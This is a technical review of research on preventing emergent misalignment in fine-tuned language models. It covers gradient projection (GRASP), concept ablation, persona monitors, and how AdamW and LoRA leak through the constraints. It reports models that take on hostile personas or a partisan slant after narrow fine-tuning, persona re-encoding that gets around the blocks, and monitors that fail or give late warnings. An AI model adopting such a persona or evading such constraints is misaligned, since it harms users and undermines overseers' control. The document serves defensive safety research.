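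Using all seven coordinates worked better than using the main axis alone. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the coordinates, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the measured rate exceeded 6%. On three new datasets, the model missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. With only the main axis, it missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The choice of directions also mattered, since replacing the seven traits with concepts such as humour and formality raised the misses to 36.9%.

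However, the monitor must be calibrated on earlier fine-tunes with measured rates of misalignment, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. Paraphrasing the prompts that define the traits raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same threshold. The monitor also gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, its first alarm came at the same checkpoint where misaligned answers passed 6%.

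### When the largest direction is the task

A simple task can produce the top singular direction. Suppose the spurious part of the gradient has strength 1 and the average task gradient has size 2. If the task gradient lies along one direction at right angles to the spurious one, it is the top singular direction, and blocking the top pair removes it. If the task gradient spreads evenly over 25 such directions, each has a strength of 0.4, and the spurious direction comes first.

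The singular values can't show which of these has happened. For example, a dataset might teach a model to answer in one fixed format and also contain many different partisan arguments. The format could then be the dominant direction and the partisan slant could form the smooth tail, with the same gap that a spurious factor would produce under Theorem 1.

In other models, the leading singular directions of the weight change can contain wanted learning. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after fine-tuning on various image collections. Most singular directions of the weight change corresponded to the training task. After training on pictures of flowers, the leading ones matched phrases such as "alpine flowers". *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) finds that many matrices in a released medical language model changed along a large number of directions,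 rather than mainly along a few. It also cautions that the size and structure of a weight change don't establish what causes the model's performance.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that their theorem rightly doesn't cover cases where its assumptions fail. But in those cases SVD still returns a top pair of singular vectors, and the training procedure would still block it. They therefore suggest inspecting the top singular vectors and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove them.

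*Watch the Weights* (2025) offers a way to do this inspection by computing the cosine between each singular vector of ΔW and the activations that an input produces. The cosine shows how strongly the input engages what fine-tuning added along that direction. The training examples are of little use here because they contain the task and the habit together. For the financial model, the inputs would have to be political questions that don't mention money and financial questions without a political slant. The SVD needs no labels, but choosing these inputs requires someone to already suspect a political slant.

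## Fine-tuning with the unwanted direction projected out of the gradient

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use the top singular pairs of one fine-tune to restrict a second one. Their method is GRASP, short for gradient projection of associated spurious patterns. It assumes that the top pair in each weight matrix connects the task to an unwanted factor, such as a hostile persona, and it retrains the model on the same data while holding that connection fixed:

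1. Fine-tune the pretrained model in the ordinary way with LoRA, for one or more passes through the data (epochs).
2. Compute the top singular pair u, v of the weight change in each adapted matrix, and discard the rest of this run.
3. Start again from the pretrained model. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient G with G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ before the optimiser uses it.

⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ equals uᵀGv. The pairs stay fixed during the second run. The projection adds very little work to each step, so most of the added compute comes from the extra fine-tune.

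### Holding one connection fixed

The number uᵀWv measures how strongly the matrix W turns an input along v into an output along u. GRASP's formula follows from requiring this number to keep its pretrained value. Let S be the change that an ordinary step would make to W. The closest permitted change S' minimises ½‖S' − S‖² subject to uᵀS'v = 0. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the minimum is at

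S' = S − λuvᵀ

Substituting this into the constraint gives uᵀSv − λ(u·u)(v·v) = 0. Both vectors have unit length, so λ = uᵀSv and

S' = S − (uᵀSv)uvᵀ

Under plain gradient descent, the step S is −ηG, so projecting the step is the same as projecting the gradient. Each matrix has its own pair, so the constraints don't interact.

Because uᵀWv is linear in W, the constraint holds exactly at any step size under plain gradient descent on the full matrix, without the curvature error that affects projections against a second loss. The experiments used AdamW and LoRA, which weaken this guarantee, though in the medical experiment the final weight changes had only a small component along the blocked pairs.

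The gradient is a sum of outer products δxᵀ, one for each token, where x is the token's input and δ is its error. The amount subtracted is therefore the sum of (u·δ)(v·x) over tokens. A token contributes only if x has a component along v and δ has a component along u.

### Removing a correlation or removing a factor

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues distinguish a factor from its spurious correlation with the task. A pretrained model may need to represent political slant to summarise a partisan article, or malicious intent to recognise an attack. Deleting these factors could damage those abilities. GRASP is meant to preserve the factors and prevent only a new dependence on them.

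For example, suppose uᵀWv is 0.5 after pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 2.5. Removing u from the layer's output reduces the value to zero, which also removes the association learned in pretraining. GRASP keeps the value at 0.5, whether or not that association was wanted.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, similarly distinguish representing a concept from relying on it. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't change when only the gender changes. Their requirement applies to the model's behaviour, while GRASP constrains one number in each matrix, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

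The contribution of v to the output along u is (uᵀWv)(v·x), and GRASP holds only the connection, uᵀWv, constant. If earlier layers learn to increase v·x from 1 to 5, a connection of 0.5 produces an output of 2.5, the same as the ordinary fine-tune produced with v·x at 1. The projections in those earlier layers make this harder only if they block the pairs that training would use to increase v·x.

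### Theorem 2

Theorem 1 concerns how well the top singular pair matches the spurious one. Theorem 2 concerns what the projection then removes. With the same assumptions and symbols (ᾱ for the spurious strength, m for the size of the average task gradient and r for its rank), the ratio of spurious gradient removed to task gradient removed is at least of the order

ᾱ√r / m

The projection removes only one component of the task gradient, and that component can't exceed the largest singular value, m/√r. If the pair is well aligned, the projection also removes nearly all of the spurious part, which has strength ᾱ. Dividing the two amounts gives the ratio, which stays the same over many steps because both amounts grow in proportion.

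If m is a fifth of ᾱ and r is 25, the ratio is 25, and the task gradient loses at most 4% of its squared length. The measured singular values support a much weaker claim. In the medical fine-tune, the first singular value is 2.3 times the second. Ignoring sampling noise, the highest ratio that even the stronger alignment bound can guarantee in that case is 2.7, though the true ratio could be higher.

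The theorem also takes the gradients as given, but blocking a direction changes the network's path through training, and therefore its gradients. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the network learning the spurious factor through other directions.

### Insecure code

In their largest experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure-code examples, training rank-32 LoRA adapters on 448 matrices. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. Since the task is to write insecure code, the task score is the percentage of vulnerable completions on 1,000 held-out prompts. The score before fine-tuning was 39.9%.

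The comparison includes v-ref, which uses the same kind of gradient projection but takes its direction from labelled answers. It also includes published results for two versions of concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes chosen directions from the activations during training.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9 |
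| CAFT, PCA directions | 0.5% | not given | 84.8 |
| CAFT, SAE directions | 2.4% | not given | 87.3 |
| v-ref, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8 |
| v-ref, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3 |

After three epochs, the model trained with GRASP gave no misaligned answers, and its task score had risen by 52.4 points, compared with 54.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. This is the strongest result for the method. After two epochs the score had risen by 46.3 points, so the projection slowed learning on the task.

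The fall from 59.1% to zero is harder to interpret. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call this measure the Betley protocol, but Nadaf says the original protocol counts only reasonably coherent answers. If the same judgements of alignment underlie both columns, at least 55 of the 59.1 points come from incoherent answers. Some of these may be code written in reply to an ordinary question, since the judge didn't filter code out. The 4.0% is therefore the better baseline for measuring a hostile persona.

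Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, if the answers were independent. The best CAFT result was 0.5%, so GRASP's lead is equivalent to four answers in 800. Its advantage in task score is larger, but the CAFT figures come from separate work with its own training runs. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the published effect of the PCA version as a roughly tenfold reduction on this model, so it was already known that most of the misalignment could be prevented during training.

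The amount of ordinary training is also unclear. The reported settings list 750 steps as about two epochs, but at the stated 32 examples per step, they would be four epochs.

### The return of misalignment under v-ref

With v-ref, 0.6% of coherent answers were misaligned after one epoch and 3.3% after two, although the projection was active throughout. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to re-encoding, in which the model comes to represent the persona along other directions.

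For example, suppose a layer has two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and later layers turn them into a persona of strength y₁ + 0.5y₂. Starting from zero, ordinary training reaches a strength of 1 with the outputs (0.8, 0.4). If the labelled direction is (1, 0), the projection leaves only y₂ free to change. First-order progress falls to 20% of its former rate, so a test partway through would make the projection look successful, even though training can still reach a strength of 1 with the outputs (0, 2).

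The top singular direction of the ordinary fine-tune would be parallel to (0.8, 0.4), and blocking it would stop the persona from developing in this layer. This may explain why GRASP did better than v-ref. GRASP blocks the direction that training actually took, while labelled answers show which activations accompany misalignment and may only partly capture that direction. Training could still build the persona in another layer.

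Fel and colleagues found the same kind of re-encoding in a toy network, where a concept removed along one fixed activation direction returned along another. Nadaf lists two other cases, both in language models. In one, training avoided a penalty on trait directions by using other directions. In the other, the effect of a penalty on misalignment-related features wore off in a second epoch. Nadaf's own method, which removes a subspace from the activations, remained effective through a second epoch.

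Continued training may favour the broad persona because it fits the data better. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that models restricted by a penalty to giving bad advice in one domain reverted to the broadly misaligned solution when training continued without the penalty. The post also reports that the broad solution reached a lower training loss. GRASP's reported results don't include further fine-tuning after the projection ends.

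Too little training might also explain the v-ref result, instead of re-encoding. After one epoch, that model had scored only 38.9 of a possible 54.0 points on the task, so it may have learned little from the data. A one-epoch ordinary fine-tune would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. It also lacks GRASP at one epoch and v-ref at three. The best available comparison is between v-ref at two epochs and GRASP at three. Their task scores were similar, and their misalignment was 3.3% and 0.0%, respectively.

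Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of using labels. Labelled answers supply only an output direction, so the two methods may also have blocked different amounts of weight change.

### Bad medical advice

In the second experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one epoch on 7,049 generated conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone. They tested for broad misalignment with the same eight questions as before.

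The researchers generated three answers to each of 50 held-out medical prompts. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how well it followed the instructions used to create the dataset. Accuracy would be a poor measure of the task, because a model that learns this dataset perfectly gives wrong advice. The average score excludes answers that didn't engage with the prompt.

Two of the comparison methods used GRASP's singular directions but removed them from activations. CAFT-time removed them during training, and inference-time ablation only when the finished model answered questions.

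| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Adherence to the dataset's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| CAFT-time | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Inference-time ablation | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without changing adherence. Inference-time ablation had a slightly lower misalignment rate, but the model refused more often. It refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP, and engaged with only 33% of the medical prompts.

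Gilligan-Lee and colleagues claim that GRASP offers a better trade-off than every baseline, but CAFT-time had clearly higher adherence. It also scored higher than the ordinary fine-tune. If deleting the factor damages the task, as they suggest in arguing for GRASP, adherence should have fallen. The untouched model's adherence isn't reported, so we can't tell how much of the 2.28 came from fine-tuning.

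The percentages correspond to only about 21 misaligned answers out of 800 after ordinary fine-tuning, 10 with CAFT-time and 4 with GRASP. A fall from 21 to 4 would be unlikely to occur by chance if all the answers were independent, but 100 answers to one question aren't independent evidence about how a model behaves in general, so Nadaf treats each question as a single unit. In one of his misaligned models, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. If most of the 21 answers came from one or two questions, a change on those questions alone could account for the whole reduction. The difference of about six answers between GRASP and CAFT-time is too small to rank the two methods.

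### Right-leaning financial advice

The political experiment used text that people had written for other purposes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues selected 16,358 posts from a collection of 250,000 financial posts in 43 Reddit communities and had GPT-4o classify their political lean. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for one epoch on the 2,385 right-leaning posts and 1,022 of the neutral ones.

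They then generated 600 continuations of political prompts unrelated to finance. GPT-4o classified each as right-leaning (1), left-leaning (0), neutral (0.5) or mixed (0.5). To measure task performance, GPT-4o scored the financial substance of 150 answers from 0 to 5, ignoring tone and politics.

| Method | Political score | Drift from pretrained | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.336 | 0 | 1.69 |
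| Ordinary fine-tune | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| CAFT-time | 0.459 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Inference-time ablation | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP reduced the drift by 55%, more than either form of activation ablation. On a prompt about the proper role of government, the ordinary fine-tune generated a claim that legislators were trying to force socialism on Americans. GRASP's continuation did not contain that claim, but it still contained a warning about predation by the state.

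The political score measures movement from the pretrained model, so a low score doesn't mean the model is politically neutral. If the pretrained model's 0.336 is the average of its individual classifications, that model leaned left, and ordinary fine-tuning moved it closer to 0.5. A score of 0.5 could come from neutral answers or from an even mixture of partisan ones.

Every fine-tuned model scored worse on the financial measure than the model it started from, and GRASP recovered only 0.22 of the 0.92 points that ordinary fine-tuning lost. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the casual style of Reddit posts, and they take GRASP's higher score as evidence that it removes the correlation while preserving the task. But the scores show no new financial skill that GRASP could have preserved. A method that made the model learn less from Reddit would also reduce both the political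 drift and the drop in financial score. GRASP reduced the drift by 55% and the drop by 24%, so a uniform slowdown in learning doesn't fully explain the results, but a comparison with shorter ordinary training would help to rule it out.

GRASP and CAFT-time differ in how much of the network they cover, as well as in where the projection acts. GRASP constrained 196 matrices across all 28 layers, while CAFT-time removed directions at ten layers, which the researchers chose using 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning examples. GRASP may have done better on drift partly because of its wider coverage.

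### Whether GRASP removed the persona

The insecure-code model's task score reached 92.3 with the top singular pair blocked. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the pair must have encoded the persona, because blocking it would have destroyed the score if it had encoded the task. This doesn't follow, because the model could have relearned the task through other directions. Yunis's image classifiers relearned the digits this way for many rounds, even though he blocked whole input directions, whereas GRASP blocks only pairs. GRASP's lower task score after two epochs would be expected if the blocked pairs carried some of the task and training had to rebuild it.

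Still, by the third epoch the model had recovered the task but not the misalignment, so the blocked pairs apparently mattered more for the misalignment, at least on these eight questions. Other work makes this plausible. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that removing one activation direction neutralises misalignment in a variety of fine-tuned models. That supports a single output direction u but is weaker evidence about the input direction v. Jason, reporting on work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, finds that optimisers that concentrate the LoRA update in fewer directions harm alignment more, and that encouraging a more even spread reduces the harm. This links misalignment to concentrated updates but doesn't identify what the top direction represents.

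The GRASP results include no repeated runs with different random seeds, no error bars, and no run that blocks a random direction. That control would be easy to beat, because a random direction in a large layer would contain only a tiny share of the gradient's squared length, so blocking it would change almost nothing. Blocking the second singular pair would be a more demanding test, since it would also remove something the ordinary fine-tune learned.

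The baselines leave out other ways of preventing misalignment during training, including all the safeguards that *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues) studies for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A poster by Kaczer (2025) had already listed a related gradient projection. This method subtracts a base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version and blocks the LoRA gradient along the difference. The blocked direction therefore represents what instruction tuning added, rather than what the harmful fine-tune added, as in GRASP.

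Independent tests of gradient projection have been less encouraging. When Nadaf removed his persona subspace from the weight gradient, the rate of misaligned answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. This doesn't directly contradict GRASP, because a subspace found in activations may miss the weight changes that produce the behaviour.

He also tried directions taken from weights, which is closer to GRASP. He derived an eight-dimensional subspace of weight changes from three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then blocked changes in that subspace during a new fine-tune. His main measure was the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. The constraint lowered it by 0.541, while the same constraint on a random subspace lowered it by 0.149, so part of the effect was specific to the chosen subspace and part came from constraining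 the weights at all. The p-value was 0.033 when he counted test items separately and 0.052 when he grouped them by prompt. In generated answers, the misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

The constraint also damaged the model's ability to portray a competent but malicious author on request, lowering its score from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it at 9.56. GRASP is supposed to preserve this kind of knowledge, because portraying a hostile character when asked is different from adopting one by default. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured misalignment, political drift and task performance, but not whether their models could still represent the unwanted factor when prompted.

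## What optimisers and low-rank adapters do to a projected gradient

GRASP's constraint is exact when plain gradient descent trains the full weight matrix W, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used AdamW and LoRA, as most people who fine-tune language models do. AdamW takes a step in a different direction from the projected gradient, and LoRA updates two thin matrices instead of W. Either can cause leakage, meaning the weights move along the direction the projection was supposed to block.

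### Adam's rescaling

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for its gradients and v for its squared gradients. Its step is

−η m / √v

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and a correction for averages that start at zero. On the first step m is the gradient itself and √v is its absolute value, so only the signs of the gradient survive.

In the earlier example, projecting the blocked direction d = (2, 1) out of the gradient g = (3, 1) left g' = (0.2, −0.4). Adam's first step with g' is −η(1, −1). The vector (1, −1) has a cosine of 0.32 with d, so 10% of its squared length lies along the blocked direction. Without the projection, the step would be −η(1, 1), and (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with d.

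The leaked part also accounts for most of the drop in task loss. The vector (1, −1) is the sum of (0.4, 0.2), which lies along d, and (0.6, −1.2), which is at right angles to d. To first order, the step lowers the task loss by 2η, and the part along d contributes 1.4η of that.

In general, Adam multiplies entry i of the gradient by its own factor Dᵢ, so the step's component along d is proportional to

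D₁d₁g'₁ + D₂d₂g'₂ + …

The projection guarantees that this sum is zero only if all the factors are equal. Masks on individual weights, like those in gradient routing, are an exception because a gradient entry of zero stays zero after rescaling. For other directions, the errors in a large matrix may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring this at each step. It divides the length of the rescaled gradient's component in the blocked subspace by the length of the whole rescaled gradient, and compares the result with the same ratio for an unprojected gradient. In the two-weight example, these ratios are 0.32 and 0.95.

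Rescaling can also make a harmless gradient harmful. In *UP-MOPD*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one student model to imitate a medical teacher and a general one. At each of 1,391 steps, they checked whether the combined gradient would raise either teacher's loss to first order, and then whether AdamW's actual update would. The gradient looked safe but the update was harmful on 1.65% of steps, and the reverse was true on 8.34%. Checking only the gradient would therefore have led to unnecessary corrections more often than it missed necessary ones.

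### Momentum and weight decay

With the usual setting, Adam keeps 90% of the average m at each step and adds 10% of the new gradient. If the projection starts partway through training, m therefore still contains a component along d from earlier gradients. Less than a tenth of that component remains after 22 steps, but in total it moves the weights as far along d as nine steps at its initial strength would (ignoring the rescaling).

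The average of squared gradients lasts much longer. With the common setting of 0.999, half of an old value remains after about 700 steps. This average can't push the weights along d by itself, but it keeps the factors Dᵢ unequal. *AdamO* (2026) describes a similar problem with penalties added to the loss, where one large spike in the penalty's gradient stays in this average and distorts later steps on the task.

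Wang, Su and Ma (2026) point out in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* that momentum built entirely from projected gradients stays within the allowed directions if those directions are fixed. If the directions change during training, this no longer holds, because the stored momentum satisfies only the old constraint. A method such as OGPSA, which refreshes its subspace every few steps, therefore has this problem at each refresh if its optimiser uses momentum.

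Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute GRASP's leakage to averages the optimiser stored before projection began. But GRASP projects from the first step of a new run, so there are no such averages if the optimiser also starts fresh. The (1, −1) example also leaks without any earlier averages.

AdamW's weight decay subtracts ηλw from the weights at every step, where λ is the decay strength. This multiplies their component along d by 1 − ηλ, whatever the projected gradient is. With η = 0.00005 and λ = 0.01, 1,000 steps shrink the component by only 0.05%. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink it by 63%, which would erase much of the pretrained content that GRASP is meant to preserve.

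LoRA avoids this because W₀ stays frozen and decay acts only on B and A. Decay shrinks both factors by the same proportion, which rescales their product, so uᵀBAv stays at zero if it is already zero.

### Projecting the update

The direct remedy is to project the step after the optimiser has computed it. This removes the leakage caused by rescaling, momentum and weight decay, but it has an unexpected side effect in the two-weight example. The table shows Adam's first step for each choice of what to project, as a vector to be multiplied by −η.

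| What is projected | Update vector | Cosine with d | First-order fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 4η |
| The gradient | (1, −1) | 0.32 | 2η |
| The update | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.2η |
| Both | (0.6, −1.2) | 0 | 0.6η |
| The gradient, in Adam's metric | (0.14, −0.29) | 0 | 0.14η |

Projecting only the update makes the task loss rise, because Adam's rescaling mixes the blocked component of the gradient g into the rest of the step before the projection is applied. Projecting both the gradient and the update avoids this. If P is the projection, D the rescaling and η the learning rate, the step is −ηPDPg and the loss falls by η(Pg)·D(Pg), which can't be negative because every factor in D is positive. With momentum, the loss can still rise, because the step then uses m, a running average of gradients, which differs from the current gradient.

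*PMOPD* (2026) projects both the gradient and the update, because its optimiser, Adafactor, rescales gradients. Zhu and colleagues project only the update, but they constrain every loss they train on, so to first order the combined loss can't rise.

The table's last row changes the projection itself. Among all steps at right angles to d, it chooses the one closest to Adam's own step, measuring distance in Adam's metric, which counts a change in weight i more heavily when Dᵢ is small. The result is

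s = −ηD(g − cd), with c = (d·Dg) / (d·Dd)

so the method subtracts a different multiple of d from the gradient and then rescales. In the example D multiplies the first entry by 1/3 and the second by 1, which makes c equal to 9/7 instead of 7/5. The step is exactly at right angles to d and never raises the task loss to first order.

*Adapt or Forget* (2026) analyses projections in this kind of metric and proves convergence bounds for Adam with them. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) applies the idea to removing knowledge from a model, but defines the metric by the square of the rescaling. The metric has to match the formula that uses it. In the example, calculating c with D² instead of D would give a step whose cosine with d is 0.50. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a metric based on how much a weight change alters the model's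 output probabilities.

Another option is to change the optimiser so that it can't leave the allowed directions. *Subspace Networks* (2025) gives every weight in a row of the matrix the same rescaling factor. This keeps an input direction v blocked, because G'v = 0 still holds when the rows of G' are multiplied by different numbers. It doesn't preserve the condition for a blocked pair, uᵀG'v = 0, which depends on contributions from different rows cancelling. *ResQAdam* (2026) runs Adam on the gradient's coordinates within a chosen subspace and then maps the result back, which keeps that part of the step inside the subspace.

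Projecting the weights, as Yunis did between rounds and during training, also removes leakage that has already accumulated. But it deletes any component the starting weights had along d. Keeping that component requires projecting the change in the weights since the start of training instead.

### Evidence on where to project

*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) compares ways to keep fine-tuning out of a protected subspace. When only the gradient was projected, 69% of the final weight change under Adam still lay in the protected subspace. Projecting the applied update kept the change entirely outside it. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) compares matched projections before and after AdamW, and likewise cautions that the resulting step can violate the constraint even when the gradient satisfies it.

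Better confinement doesn't always produce a much better model. Across eight benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues' student averaged 59.1 with ordinary training, 59.0 with gradient projection and 60.0 with update projection. About two thirds of the gap between the two projections came from a single mathematics exam, on which the student scored 40.4 with gradient projection and 45.8 with update projection. On a second set of six benchmarks, covering mathematics, code and instruction following, update projection again led, by 32.7 to 31.6.

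### How LoRA changes the projected gradient

LoRA can cause leakage even with plain gradient descent. Let G be the gradient with respect to W = W₀ + BA, leaving out LoRA's constant scale factor. Small changes dB and dA alter W by dB·A + B·dA, so the chain rule gives

gradient for B = GAᵀ, gradient for A = BᵀG

Suppose the projection replaces G with G', where uᵀG'v = 0, and the chain rule passes G' on to the factors. One step changes B by −ηG'Aᵀ and A by −ηBᵀG'. Multiplying out the new product and subtracting the old one gives

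ΔW = −η(G'AᵀA + BBᵀG') + η²G'AᵀBᵀG'

The part proportional to η changes uᵀWv by

−η(uᵀG'AᵀAv + uᵀBBᵀG'v)

This is certain to be zero only if AᵀAv is a multiple of v and BBᵀu is a multiple of u. Otherwise the factors mix v with other inputs and u with other outputs, and the projection doesn't block those combinations.

The earlier gradient has rows (2, 6) and (1, 3), and u and v are both (1, 0). Blocking the pair leaves G' with rows (0, 6) and (1, 3). For a rank-one LoRA adapter with A = (1, 1) and B starting at zero, the gradient for B is then (6, 4), and the first step changes W by −η times a matrix with rows (6, 6) and (4, 4). The blocked entry moves by −6η. It would have moved by −8η without the projection, so the projection prevents only a quarter of the movement. This A gives both inputs the same weight, so any update to B caused by the second input also changes the weights for the first.

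### Enforcing the constraint on the factors

GRASP's published algorithm projects the gradient for W but doesn't specify how to update B and A from the result. The simple formula depends on the derivation's assumption that W is the trained variable.

If B and A are the trained variables, the constraint involves both. A small change in them alters uᵀBAv by uᵀ(dB)Av + uᵀB(dA)v. To keep this at zero, write g_B and g_A for the two ordinary gradients and compute

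λ = (uᵀg_B Av + uᵀB g_A v) / (‖Av‖² + ‖Bᵀu‖²)

The next step is to subtract λu(Av)ᵀ from g_B and λ(Bᵀu)vᵀ from g_A. Under plain gradient descent, this removes the leakage proportional to η, leaving only the η² term. In the rank-one example, the correction changes B's gradient from (8, 4) to (0, 4). This stops the blocked entry from moving, but it also stops the entry beside it, which should have changed by −6η. A higher rank would reduce this side effect.

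One can avoid the side effect by building the constraint into the model and computing with

W = W₀ + BA − (uᵀBAv)uvᵀ

With the extra term, uᵀWv equals uᵀW₀v, apart from rounding, whatever the optimiser does to B and A. The chain rule gives G' automatically. In the example, the first step changes W by −η times a matrix with rows (0, 6) and (4, 4), which keeps the wanted change of −6η. The extra term can raise the rank of the weight change by one, but the term can be merged into W after training.

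Other work tries to make LoRA follow the full gradient more closely. *AltLoRA* (2025) and *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) update the two factors alternately. *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) rescales the factors' gradients so that the combined change is as close to the full gradient as LoRA allows. These methods reduce the distortion, but the closest change can still have a component along uvᵀ.

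### Separating the two sources of leakage

Wang and colleagues measured both sources in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned two text-classification tasks in sequence with the same adapter. They stored the main input directions from the first task and projected them out of A's gradient during the second. After 625 steps, they divided the length of the weight change along those directions by the length of the whole change.

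| Method | Share of the change along protected inputs |
|---|---|
| Project A's gradient | 19.12% |
| Also project A's update | 16.44% |
| Project A's gradient and freeze B | 15.33% |
| All three | 0.005% |

Projecting A's update stops Adam from moving A along the protected inputs, but A already responds to those inputs after the first task, so any change to B still alters the layer's response to them. Freezing B prevents this, but Adam's rescaling can still move A along the protected inputs. Weight decay had no effect because it was turned off in these runs.

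On a sequence of four tasks, the complete method reduced average forgetting to 0.91 percentage points, from 2.50 with gradient projection alone. But it also lowered accuracy on each task, measured just after the model learned it, from 82.2% to 81.1%.

The solution is easier for a new adapter because B starts at zero, so one can remove the protected inputs from A without changing the model. If A never regains them, BA can't respond to them, no matter how B changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests of this design, projecting A's update as well as its gradient didn't reduce forgetting further. Forgetting was 0.46 points with the extra projection and 0.36 without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

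### The leakage measured in GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked the final weights of their medical-advice model. For each of its 196 adapted matrices they calculated

ρ = |uᵀΔWv| / ‖ΔW‖

where u and v are the blocked pair and ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the whole weight change. A value of 1 would mean that the whole change lay along that pair.

| Model | Mean ρ | Median ρ | Highest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
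| Ordinary fine-tune | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.976 |
| GRASP | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.061 |

The reduction ranged from 18-fold to 515-fold across the matrices. The blocked pairs therefore remained nearly unused in the finished model, even though training used AdamW and LoRA.

It is less clear that the projection caused this. The ordinary fine-tune has a high ρ by construction, because u and v are its own largest directions, while GRASP's model comes from a second run. LoRA usually starts A with random values. If A changes little during training, a rank-16 adapter responds only to inputs in the random 16-dimensional subspace it started with. In a layer with 1,536 inputs, the width of this model, a direction v from a run with a different random A would typically have only about 1% of its squared length in that subspace. This would limit ρ to about 0.10 even without a projection. The objection doesn't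 apply if both runs started from the same A. A second ordinary fine-tune, starting from the same A as the GRASP run, would show whether the projection was the cause.

Leakage may also be harmful even when ρ is small. *PaLoRA* (2026) models the damage to an old task as the square of the leakage along each protected pair, multiplied by the curvature of the old task's loss in that direction. The same amount of leakage can therefore do much more damage in some directions than in others.

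It also does not show that the unwanted feature is absent, because training may have re-encoded that feature through other directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report ρ only for the medical model. Measuring leakage in the v-ref model, whose misalignment rose again in the second epoch, would help show whether the persona returned through the blocked direction or through new ones.

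## Projecting activations compared with projecting gradients

GRASP restricts a model's weight updates without changing its forward computation, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), one of the methods GRASP was compared with, changes the forward computation during training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) find directions that represent an unwanted concept, remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and then run the finished model without any intervention.

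### How deleting activations changes the gradients

CAFT acts on the residual stream, the running list of activations that each block of a language model reads from and adds to. If the columns of Q are the unwanted directions, it replaces the activations h with

h' = Ph, where P = I − QQᵀ

Later layers then compute their outputs without anything that h contained along Q. By the chain rule, the error signal travelling backwards through the same point is also multiplied by P. A matrix that writes into the stream just before the projection, with input s and error δ, therefore has the gradient

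Pδsᵀ

and can't learn to write along Q. A matrix that reads the stream just after the projection has a gradient of the form ε(Ph)ᵀ, where ε is its own output error, so it can't learn to respond to anything along Q (ignoring the normalisation between blocks). One activation projection thus blocks output directions in some matrices and input directions in others. It also alters the gradients of every earlier layer, because their error signals pass through the same point.

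The factor that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues want to preserve is missing only during training, because the pretrained weights can write and read along Q again afterwards. The drawback is that the model then runs a different computation from the one it was trained with.

### CAFT's main results

CAFT needs no examples of the unwanted behaviour outside the training domain. The researchers looked for directions using only the training data or an ordinarily fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. One method was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. The other was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network like the one used to isolate the toxic persona in GPT-4o. A person then read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction and chose which directions to delete. Some of the chosen directions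 responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.

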